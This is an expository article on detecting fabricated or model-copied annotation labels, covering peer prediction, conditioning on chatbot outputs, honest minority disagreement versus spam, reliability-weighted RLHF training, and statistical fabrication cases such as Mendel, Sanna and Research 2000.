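Suppose every annotator looks at the scans and the hospital knows how their labels are related. If one annotator says "fracture", another will say the same about that scan 73.5% of the time. If the first says "no fracture", the second will say "fracture" 13.6% of the time. The hospital converts each label into the matching forecast of whether another annotator will say "fracture", and pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. This rule pays most on average for the forecast the annotator believes. So when the others are honest, an annotator who has just seen a fracture earns most on average by saying so.

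However, honesty is only one of the stable outcomes under this rule. Annotators who look at the scans and report honestly earn about 0.86 per scan. If they all answer "no fracture" every time, they earn 0.98, and no annotator gains by being the only one to stop doing so.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. One model predicts another's answer to a question, and a third model earns credit if its own answer improves that prediction.

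### Correlated agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh showed in 2013 that whoever commissions the labels doesn't need to know in advance how different annotators' labels are related if the annotators answer many yes-or-no questions. Shnayder and colleagues extended this in 2016 to questions with more than two possible answers. Their method, correlated agreement, gives a bonus when two annotators agree about the same item and a penalty when one annotator's label matches the other's label on a different item.

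Here are five scans, with F for "fracture" and a dash for "no fracture":

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Scan 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | F | F | – | – | – |
| Peer | F | F | – | – | F |
| Constant annotator | – | – | – | – | – |

The annotator matches the peer on four of the five scans, for a bonus of 0.8. Pairing each of the annotator's labels with the peer's labels on the other four scans gives 20 mixed pairs, and 8 of them match, for a penalty of 0.4. The score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The constant annotator matches the peer on two of the five scans and in 8 of the 20 mixed pairs, so the score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

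When there are more than two possible answers, two labels count as agreeing, even if they differ, when they appear together on the same item more often than chance would predict. For example, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" may well agree in this sense on a scale for comparing chatbot replies.

With the hospital's thousand scans, the expected scores are:

| Pair | Match on the same scan | Match on different scans | Score |
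|---|---|---|---|
| Two lookers | 82.0% | 55.1% | 0.269 |
| Looker and copier | 80.6% | 58.4% | 0.222 |
| Looker and guesser | 56.4% | 56.4% | 0 |
| Two constant annotators | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 63.7% | 0.363 |

The penalty removes the advantage of everyone giving the common answer, such as "no fracture", but annotators can still benefit from copying a language model. Once more than a quarter of an annotator's peers are copiers, copying earns a higher average score than looking.

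The standard model, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes it, also assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution and that each annotator follows the same strategy throughout. An annotator who looks at the easy scans and copies labels for the hard ones doesn't fit this model.

### Subtracting what the model already knows

Zhang and colleagues adapted correlated agreement to handle annotators who copy their labels from a language model. The requester also has a language model label the items, then compares annotators only across items that the model gave the same label. The hospital adapted the permutation test in the same way, but it compared an annotator's labels with the images instead of with another annotator's labels.

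Write L₁ and L₂ for two annotators' labels on an item and Z for the answer the requester got from the model. The method works as follows:

1. For each model answer k and each pair of labels h and l, calculate how much more often the pair occurs than chance would predict:

   Δ(h, l, k) = Pr(L₁ = h, L₂ = l | Z = k) − Pr(L₁ = h | Z = k) · Pr(L₂ = l | Z = k)

2. Count h and l as agreeing, among items where the model answered k, if Δ is positive.
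3. For each item an annotator labelled, pick a random peer who labelled it too. Add a point if their labels agree. Subtract a point if the annotator's label agrees with the peer's label on another item that got the same answer from the model.
4. Average the points for each model answer, then weight the averages by how often the model gave that answer.

For two honest annotators, the expected score is half of this quantity, a measure of how much their labels reveal about each other once Z is known:

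I(L₁; L₂ | Z) = Σₖ Pr(Z = k) · Σₕ,ₗ |Δ(h, l, k)|

At the hospital, two annotators who look at the scans score 0.133 within each group of scans that got the same answer from the chatbot, because they agree about which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. An annotator who copies the chatbot gives every scan in a group the same label, so the bonus and the penalty cancel and any pair that includes a copier scores zero.

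### Two assumptions, one of which held

That example makes the method look more effective than it is, because the hospital had the exact replies the copiers pasted. In practice, each copier asks the chatbot separately and may get a different answer to the same question.

Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees. One relies on the strong assumption that a requester who has Z learns almost nothing more about the truth from a copier's answer and, if the requester also knows the truth, almost nothing about another copier's answer. If this holds and honest labels still share enough information, no strategy can beat honest work by more than a small margin.

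The other guarantee covers only "naive strategies", in which the annotator examines some items and copies or guesses the labels for the rest. It holds if, given Z, two honest annotators' labels reveal more about each other than a copier's labels reveal about those of an honest annotator or another copier.

To test which assumption holds, the researchers used two collections of real labels. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale, with two ordinary annotators and two experts on each pair. They then had five language models answer every question three times, once to serve as the requester's sample and twice to simulate annotators who copy.

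The strong assumption failed because two answers from the same model remained correlated even given a third. Suppose a chatbot leans towards "fracture" on half the scans and "no fracture" on the other half, and 90% of the time gives the answer it leans towards. If two copiers ask it separately, their answers score 0.32 against each other. Conditioning on a third answer lowers this only to 0.115, because the third answer sometimes differs from the chatbot's leaning.

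The weak assumption nearly always held when the requester sampled the same model as the copier. Two people's labels shared more information than a copier's and a person's did in every dataset, and more than two copiers' did in all but one of 100 combinations of models and label types. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot comparisons, where the shared information was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people. Before any conditioning, GPT-4's labels on those comparisons shared more information with a human expert's labels than another expert's did, so agreement alone would have favoured the copier.

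### Catching simulated copiers

Nobody knows which of the original annotators cheated, so Zhang and colleagues planted cheaters of their own. They treated the original labels as honest and replaced a random share of the annotators, up to 20% of each kind, with three types of cheater: copiers of a language model, guessers who matched the overall frequencies of the labels, and annotators who gave the most common label 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. With GPT-4 as both the copiers' model and the requester's, the average AUCs over many such mixtures were:

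| Labels | Conditioned on GPT-4 | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot comparisons | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hateful | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Offensive | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Toxic | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Conditioning produces a large gain only in the chatbot comparisons, where the bad cases matter more than the average. In the worst tenth of mixtures, ordinary correlated agreement had an AUC of 0.43 or less, so it tended to rank honest annotators as more suspect than cheaters. Conditioning raised that limit to 0.77.

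This is also the one combination where the weak assumption failed. The method probably still worked because copiers never exceeded a fifth of the annotators, so a copier's random peer was usually someone who wasn't copying. It might fail if most annotators were copiers, as on Mechanical Turk in Xu and Malkin's survey.

The result for the chatbot comparisons doesn't hold for the other four models. When copiers used GPT-3.5 or one of three small open models, the Dawid-Skene model had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97, at least as good as conditioning. Copiers who are few, or whose models differ, look like outliers, so older methods catch them. On the hateful comments, conditioning didn't help with GPT-3.5, but with the small models it reached an AUC of about 0.85, against roughly 0.70 for correlated agreement and 0.77 for Dawid-Skene.

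These AUCs combine all three kinds of cheater, so they could hide poor detection of copiers, as the overall AUC for the hospital's trusted scans did.

The requester doesn't have to run the model on every question. In nearly every case where sampling the model's answers to all the questions beat ordinary correlated agreement, sampling its answers to half of them did too.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for written work on reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores for praise or criticism of things like novelty and clarity. They then removed the part of each list of scores that pointed in the same direction as the scores of a model-written review. Comparing what remained identified simulated copiers better than comparing whole reviews, but the researchers saw plenty of room for improvement because human reviewers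 disagree so much.

### Where conditioning falls short

Simulated copiers are simpler than real ones. They paste every answer without editing it, and they use a known model. Some of the annotators treated as honest may also have copied, because the chatbot comparisons come from Prolific and a dataset published in 2024, when copying was already common on Prolific. If the method flags one of these real copiers, the flag is counted as a false accusation.

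The requester also has to guess which model the annotators use. Conditioning on a different one often leaves much of the copiers' shared information in place. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each likely model and keeping the lowest, which should be reasonably high for an honest annotator but low for a copier. In their test, copiers chose between two models known to the requester, whereas real copiers have dozens to choose from.

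All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. More capable models could weaken the method in a way that better sampling can't fix. If the hospital's chatbot improved to 99% sensitivity and specificity, two annotators who looked at the scans would score only 0.013 after conditioning, because the chatbot's labels would already explain almost all of their agreement. With a thousand scans and one peer, that score is about twice the standard error. Zhang and colleagues add that once models clearly surpass people, any agreement that remains between people after conditioning may come from shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

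Annotators who mix their own judgement with the model's are even harder to detect. Suppose an annotator examines every scan and answers "fracture" if they see one or the chatbot reports one. Scored against someone who looked at the scans, this annotator gets a conditioned score of 0.102, the same as someone who examines 76% of the scans and copies the rest. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two annotators who report only what they saw score lower than two who both blend their answers with a model's.

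Blending doesn't require intent to cheat. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective questions, in which some saw a model's suggested labels before choosing their own. Those annotators worked no faster than the others but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers graded models against these labels, F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were as much as 0.56 higher for some categories than when they used labels from people working alone.

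## Telling invention from honest disagreement

Many of the labels used to train chatbots have no fixed answer, because they record whether a comment is offensive or which of two replies is better. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people who are all giving their best judgement. The Dawid-Skene model and related models treat every such difference as an error by one of them.

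### How a minority comes to look like spammers

Ten annotators label 1,000 online comments as offensive or harmless. Only two of them belong to a community that many of the comments are about. All ten read every comment and report their honest view.

| Comments | Number | The eight say | The two say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insults | 250 | Offensive | Offensive |
| Small talk | 250 | Harmless | Harmless |
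| The community's own slang, which sounds rude to outsiders | 250 | Offensive | Harmless |
| Coded insults that outsiders don't recognise | 250 | Harmless | Offensive |

The eight annotators in the majority call 500 comments offensive and 500 harmless. The remaining two agree with them on 250 comments in each group. If the majority's view counts as the truth, the two have a sensitivity and specificity of 50%, the same as someone labeling by coin toss. Their spammer score is zero, and EM gives their votes no weight. A model that lets comments differ in difficulty still estimates a single answer for each one.

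The two annotators agree with each other on all 1,000 comments, while two annotators tossing separate coins would agree on about 500. This agreement is evidence of a second view, but it doesn't show that the view is honest, since annotators who secretly use the same coin tosses also agree every time. Survey researchers similarly dispute how much near-duplicate interviews prove.

Planted comments can help or hurt, depending on which rows they come from. If they come from all four rows and the eight supply the answers, the two will score about 50%, like a coin-tosser, and fail. If they come only from the first two rows, the two will score 100% and a coin-tosser will still score about 50%.

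*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single right answer for each item with one for each group of annotators. In its model, an annotator either gives their own group's answer or answers from a personal spamming habit. In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority, and five labels on each of 500 items, the model's estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that also includes spamming habits but allows only one right answer per item.

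The views of small groups remain difficult to recover. If five annotators chosen at random label an item, there is a 33% chance that none of them belongs to a 20% minority. In the simulations, five labels per item recovered the views of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but even fifteen were too few for a 10% minority. The method also requires data on who belongs to which group. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on its labels predicted each group's ratings better than those trained on ordinary aggregated labels. They did no better on ratings of offensiveness, perhaps because people's disagreements depended on something other than age, race, gender and education.

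### What spam filters remove

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested MACE and two agreement-based filters on two real datasets that still included the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the people (15%) as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom (19%) were marked as spammers. The creators used several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, but some of their verdicts may be wrong.

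On the survey, no filter at any setting classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer corrects one classification and removing an honest person adds an error, so at least half of the people removed at every setting were honest. On the harm judgements, the best filters helped only until they had removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators.

Most of the spammers' labels were distributed like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their labels were less random than those of the honest annotators. A filter that looks for erratic or unusual labels therefore tends to miss spammers and remove dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels alone.

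### Labels with no settled opinion behind them

Honest annotators can also produce labels that carry no information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many of these judgements record no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

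They place responses on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values:

| Response | Where it comes from | Signal | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but the task demands an answer | None | Exclude or give less weight |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread or misunderstood the task | None | Fix the task or screen annotators |
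| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may still be forming | Strong | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

Statistically, a non-attitude is a fabricated label, even if the annotator read the reply carefully and had no wish to deceive.

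Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. An annotator's answers should stay much the same when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the order of presentation changes. Answers to different items about the same value should also be consistent with each other. None of these checks detects annotators who consistently interpret the question differently, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

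The researchers applied the first diagnostic to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

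### Noise removed or people silenced

To study disagreement, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, built a dataset in which a hundred people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in this dataset flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the prompts.

Their appendix gives smaller numbers. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, took a majority vote with 50 as the cutoff, and compared the results with votes drawn from all the annotators. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The headline figure is close to the sum of the two, so the effect of filtering alone is probably nearer 11%.

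If the discarded ratings were noise, the flipped verdicts are corrections. This reading is supported by the fact that demographics, politics and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter doesn't single out an obvious social group. Noise could also explain why the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, since random ratings average 50, which would be 13 points too low if careful ratings averaged 63.

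But the same gap could mean that the filter removes people with a more permissive view of harm. Li and colleagues found that ratings varied with education, politics and experience of online abuse, although such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation on their own. They also chose mostly borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the verdict. The filter would probably flip fewer verdicts in an ordinary dataset.

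The measure of inconsistency makes it hard to choose between these readings. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. Instead, the researchers took the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for support to a request for methods. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will look inconsistent, while one who gives all five a 90 based on the topic alone will look perfectly consistent. The flipped verdicts therefore show that the choice of annotators matters, but not which annotators to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

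### Learning whom to trust during training

Some training methods estimate reliability and teach the model at the same time. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, assume that annotator i either gives the model's answer or guesses uniformly among the K possible labels. For a question Q,

Pr(L = y | Q, i) = βᵢ · P(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

where P(y | Q) is the model's own probability for label y and βᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's expertise. Training adjusts the model and every β together to minimise the sum of −log Pr(L | Q, i) over all the labels.

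Suppose an annotator chooses one of four possible labels, one that the model gives a 20% probability. If the annotator's β is 0.9, the label has 88% of the effect on the model that it would have in ordinary training. If β is 0.1, it has only 8%, because the label was probably a guess.

A model trained this way on one label per comment reached 92.4% accuracy at identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments labelled by crowd workers, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels available, it reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained on Dawid-Skene's answers. The researchers had picked the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least, which favours any method that gives annotators different weights. The method made almost no difference on emotion labels from trained raters who were similar to one another in quality. The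 largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

One simulation used questions with two possible answers. Each question was labelled by one of three annotators, two of whom were wrong 90% of the time. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training and 76% with REALM. Most of the labels came from the two dishonest annotators, so the labels alone would have favoured them, and the model's existing knowledge presumably made the difference. That helps when the model is right, but an honest annotator whose views differ from the model's would lose influence in the same way. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they aim to recover a reference answer, not to represent a range of views.

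Reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO) does something similar for comparisons of chatbot replies. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first run the Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. They discard the ties. They then train on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair's loss is

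−w · log σ(b · [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model, b sets how closely the two must stay together, and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. RGPO adds the weight w, which rises with agreement among annotators and counts reliable ones more:

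w = ½ · (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

H is the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. λ controls how sharply the weight changes with H. With λ at 1 and four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and an even split 0.50.

The weights are mild, and most of the benefit seems to come from the first stage, Dawid-Skene. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies, Llama-3-8B won 43.7% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 46.6% after RGPO. Removing the weights lowered the RGPO figure to 45.4%, and removing the Dawid-Skene stage lowered it to 42.5%. Results for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, were mixed, and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. RGPO brought larger gains when added to SimPO, a less stable training method.

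Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method, RGPO, raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other. It discards ties, so it loses nearly a third of the comparisons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of the same two datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. Much of what RGPO discards may therefore be honest difference of opinion, and this loss would not show up in an AI judge's win rate.

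### Checks that don't need a right answer

Showing an annotator the same item twice checks their answers only against each other, so someone with an unusual opinion can pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between. Twenty repeats are as good at telling a coin-tosser from someone who gives the same answer 90% of the time as 20 planted scans are at telling a coin-tosser from an annotator who is 90% accurate.

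Rewording a repeated item makes it harder for an annotator to match their earlier answer from memory, but the two versions have to mean the same thing. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. PluriHarms treats the requests as equivalent, but their average ratings were 80 and 65, so many annotators may have seen a real difference.

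Response time does not reliably separate invented labels from sincere ones. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that people with strong preferences tend to answer quickly, so a fast answer can be sincere. *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017), a study of emotional reactions to images, identified about 200 suspect participants by hand and found that these participants had not necessarily spent less time than the others. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's own answers, which avoids penalising people who read fast.

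The most informative check is whether an annotator's disagreements with the majority depend on the content of the comments. The two minority annotators disagree with the majority on slang and coded insults, which is a pattern a classifier could learn. There would be no such pattern in the disagreements of an annotator who tossed a coin. A permutation test that shuffles the two annotators' labels only among comments with the same majority label would detect the pattern.

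| Annotator | Same answer on repeats | Same answer after rewording | Labels follow content beyond the majority's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | Half the time | Half the time | No |
| Constant annotator | Always | Always | No |
| Honest, without a settled view | Often not | Often not | Little or not at all |
| Honest minority member | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Copier of a chatbot | Usually | Usually | Yes, where the chatbot differs from the majority |

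An honest labeler who holds a minority view and one who copies a chatbot get the same results, so the requester also has to compare labels among items to which the chatbot gave the same answer. An honest labeler without a settled view can look much like one who tosses a coin. That distinction may not matter for training, since neither supplies a usable label, but it matters a great deal to the person accused of cheating.

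Asking for reasons can also help. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels on 500 language-inference items and later judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after the annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 remained when their peers' judgements decided. People withdrew some of their own mistakes, but letting peers decide again risks outvoting an honest minority.

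### Why half of those flagged may be honest

Suppose 5% of annotators fabricate their labels, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest annotators. Among 1,000 annotators, it flags 45 of the 50 fabricators and about 48 of the 950 honest people. Just over half of those flagged are honest, and the share depends heavily on how common fabrication is:

| Share who fabricate | Fabricators flagged per 1,000 | Honest people flagged per 1,000 | Honest share of those flagged |
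|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 15% | 135 | 43 | 24% |
| 19% | 171 | 41 | 19% |

The last two rows use the rates from Fleisig and colleagues' datasets, although the filters they tested came nowhere near this test's accuracy.

The test at 5% still works well for cleaning data. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, deleting the flagged annotators' work removes 5% of the honest labels and cuts the fabricated share from 5% to about 0.6%. But the test is poor grounds for dismissal, since about 48 honest people would lose their jobs along with 45 fabricators.

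The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest annotators hold a minority view, and the test wrongly flags 30% of them but only 2% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still about 5%, but deleting everyone flagged would remove about 30% of the minority's labels.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, and an employer who acts only when an annotator fails both tests, about 40 fabricators and 2 honest people would still be flagged. A second test that also assumes one right answer would flag many of the same dissenters. Repeated items or unambiguous planted questions would be better, followed by a conversation with the annotator.

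Deleted labels should stay on file with the reason for their removal. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and found only two that still had both the spammers' answers and enough labels per question to measure disagreement.

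## Traces of invention in numbers

Some labels are numbers, such as a rating out of 100, a blood pressure reading or the percentage of voters who approve of a politician. Chance affects real measurements in predictable ways, and people who invent numbers usually get some of those effects wrong, most often by including too little randomness.

Suppose the hospital sends an annotator random batches of 100 scans and asks only for the number of fractures in each. The true average is 30. Honest counts would have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a 24 or a 36 would be unremarkable. An annotator who knew the average but opened no files might report 30, 31, 29, 30, 30, 31, 29, 30, 31 and 29. Each count is plausible on its own, but ten random batches would all stay this close to 30 less than one time in a million.

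### Fit that is too good

The chi-squared test measures how far a set of counts lies from a theory's predictions. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then it adds up the results. If the theory is right, the total averages the degrees of freedom, which is the number of counts that can vary freely. The ten batches should give about 10, but the invented counts give 0.29.

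Statisticians usually look for totals that are too large, because these suggest that the theory is wrong. Ronald Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, looked at the other end. Gregor Mendel had founded genetics in the 1860s by crossing peas and counting the offspring. His theory predicted three round seeds for every wrinkled one, and 7,324 seeds gave him 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, only 19 away from the prediction. That is unremarkable by itself, but Fisher added up all the experiments:

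| Mendel's experiments | Expected total | Actual total | Chance of a closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Ratios in pollen and egg cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.13% |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.3 | 5% |
| Individual plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 0.007% |

In *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, Pires and Branco (2010) simulated the experiments a million times and found an even lower overall chance, about 0.002%.

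Fisher also found that some counts matched a prediction that was slightly wrong. Mendel expected two-thirds of the plants showing a dominant trait to be hybrids. To identify them, he grew ten offspring from each plant and called the parent a hybrid if any of the ten lacked the trait. But a hybrid has a 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% chance of producing ten offspring that all show it, so this test would misclassify some hybrids as pure. Among 600 plants, Mendel should have counted about 222 as pure. He counted 201, almost exactly the 200 that his uncorrected theory predicted. A later experiment had the same problem, if Mendel again grew ten offspring per plant, and Fisher put the odds of the combined discrepancy at 1 in 444. Matching a wrong prediction is stronger evidence of invention than closely fitting a correct one. Similarly, an annotator who repeats a mistake in the answer key has probably seen the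 key.

Fisher thought an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have been responsible. Later writers proposed more innocent causes. A 2022 review, *Mendel*, describes how researchers collected other geneticists' counts and used them to rule out one of these, an unusual way of forming reproductive cells in peas. Pires and Branco instead blame an unconscious bias. *Statistical Inference* (2016) summarises their suggestion that Mendel may have run several experiments and reported the ones that fit best. This could easily explain the close fit. If he had made all 84 comparisons twice and kept the closer result each time, the chi-squared total would have averaged about 31, well below his 41.6.

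Pires and Branco note, however, that two earlier reanalyses found the pattern more consistent with adjusted results than with omitted ones. The only repeated experiment in Mendel's paper also fits their explanation badly. After a disappointing 60:40 split where he expected 2:1, Mendel repeated the experiment, got 65:35, and published both results.

The test can show that numbers did not come from straightforward random sampling, but it can't distinguish invention from selective reporting. It can also flag honest numbers when the sampling isn't random. If the hospital deliberately put 30 broken bones in every batch, a very accurate annotator would honestly report almost the same number each time.

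### Spread that is too even

People who invent data for several groups often make the averages differ as their theory requires but leave the groups otherwise alike. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes how published averages and standard deviations revealed that two psychologists had invented data.

Lawrence Sanna published experiments on whether standing somewhere high makes people kinder. Volunteers on a theatre's stage, in its orchestra pit or at an ordinary height poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The average helpings were very different, at 40, 86 and 66 grams respectively, but the standard deviations were almost the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

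With 15 people in a group, the standard deviation has a standard error of about 25.11 / √30 = 4.58 grams. The three groups' standard deviations differed from one another by only about an eighth of that. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times and got standard deviations this similar in 1.3% of runs. The simulation gave all three groups the same true spread, which favours the accused, because groups with different spreads would match even less often. A 1.3% chance is still weak grounds for an accusation, so Simonsohn combined the paper's three experiments. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as those reported. For an earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues, the chance of such similar standard deviations was below 1 in 58 billion.

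Simonsohn then looked for harmless explanations. Other researchers who used similar methods had reported much more varied standard deviations, so the measures weren't the cause. The raw data ruled out a misprint. They also showed that, in one experiment, the gap between the highest and lowest values was exactly 10 in all three groups, although extreme values normally vary widely from sample to sample.

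In the second case, Dirk Smeesters reported quiz scores for 12 groups, and the averages that his theory predicted would be similar were too similar. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as close to each other as his. Smeesters suggested that he might have miscoded two questions, but marking answers with the wrong key adds noise, and his data had too little. Both universities investigated, and both researchers resigned.

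Standard deviations can also be similar for honest reasons. Ratings from 1 to 5 leave little room for spreads to differ, and measuring the same people in every condition makes the conditions resemble each other. The best protection against mistaking such similarity for fabrication is to compare the results with genuine data on the same measure, as Simonsohn did with his comparison papers.

### First digits and last digits

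Benford's law gives the expected frequency of each first digit d:

Pr(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law suits quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns. A town of 1,000 has to double before its first digit changes, while one of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11%. Someone who invents numbers and spreads the first digits evenly will start too many of them with 8 or 9.

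Benford's law of first digits does not apply to most labels. It requires a scale with a true zero, a range from about 1 to 1,000,000, no cut-offs and no preference for round numbers. Genuine measurements of adults' heights in centimetres, for example, nearly all start with 1.

Each last digit should appear about 10% of the time if the measurements are precise compared with how much they vary. Testing this takes at least 50 numbers. People who make up numbers may favour some digits and avoid others, but honest people who round do this too. The person who rated the same chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would fail a last-digit test without inventing anything.

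### Research 2000

A 2010 dispute over polling data centred on pairs of digits. Research 2000, a US polling firm, had run a weekly national poll for the political blog Daily Kos since early 2009. In June 2010, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight rated the firm among the least accurate pollsters, and Daily Kos dropped it. Mark Grebner, a political consultant, had already noticed odd patterns in the weekly reports. He examined them with Michael Weissman, a retired physicist, and Jonathan Weissman, a wildlife research technician.

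In the poll of 3 June, 43% of men and 59% of women had a favourable view of Barack Obama. For Nancy Pelosi, the figures were 22% and 52%, and for Harry Reid 28% and 36%. In each pair, the numbers are either both odd or both even. Grebner, Weissman and Weissman (2010), in *R2K polls*, found this match in 776 of the 778 pairs of favourable ratings in the weekly polls and 777 of the 778 pairs of unfavourable ones.

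Men and women are separate samples. For most of the period each poll covered 2,400 people, so sampling error alone would typically move each sex's percentage by more than a point. Whether the two numbers matched should have been as unpredictable as whether two tossed coins match. A series of 778 matches and mismatches can turn out in 2⁷⁷⁸ ways, or about 1.6 × 10²³⁴. The number of ways to get at least 776 matches is

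1 + 778 + (778 × 777) / 2 = 303,032

Dividing one by the other gives a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²²⁸ for the favourable ratings and about 1 in 2 × 10²³¹ for the unfavourable ones.

This proves that the firm didn't simply tabulate and round separate results for men and women. It doesn't show whether someone slightly adjusted real data or invented all of it, so Grebner and colleagues ran two more tests.

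One test compared Obama's margin (the percentage favourable minus the percentage unfavourable) among about 600 independents with his margin among about 120 supporters of other parties each week. Over 60 weeks, sampling error should have given the difference between the two margins a variance of at least 80.5. The actual variance was 9.9, and the chance of random sampling producing one that low is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. The average squared week-to-week change in the difference was even further below the expected value, at 1.5 instead of about 161.

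The other test counted how often a national figure stayed the same from one week to the next. Figures often moved up or down by one point but rarely stayed the same. Sampling error would blur any real pattern like this, so the chance of seeing it in real data was again below 1 in 10¹⁶. People who make up random sequences are known to avoid repeats.

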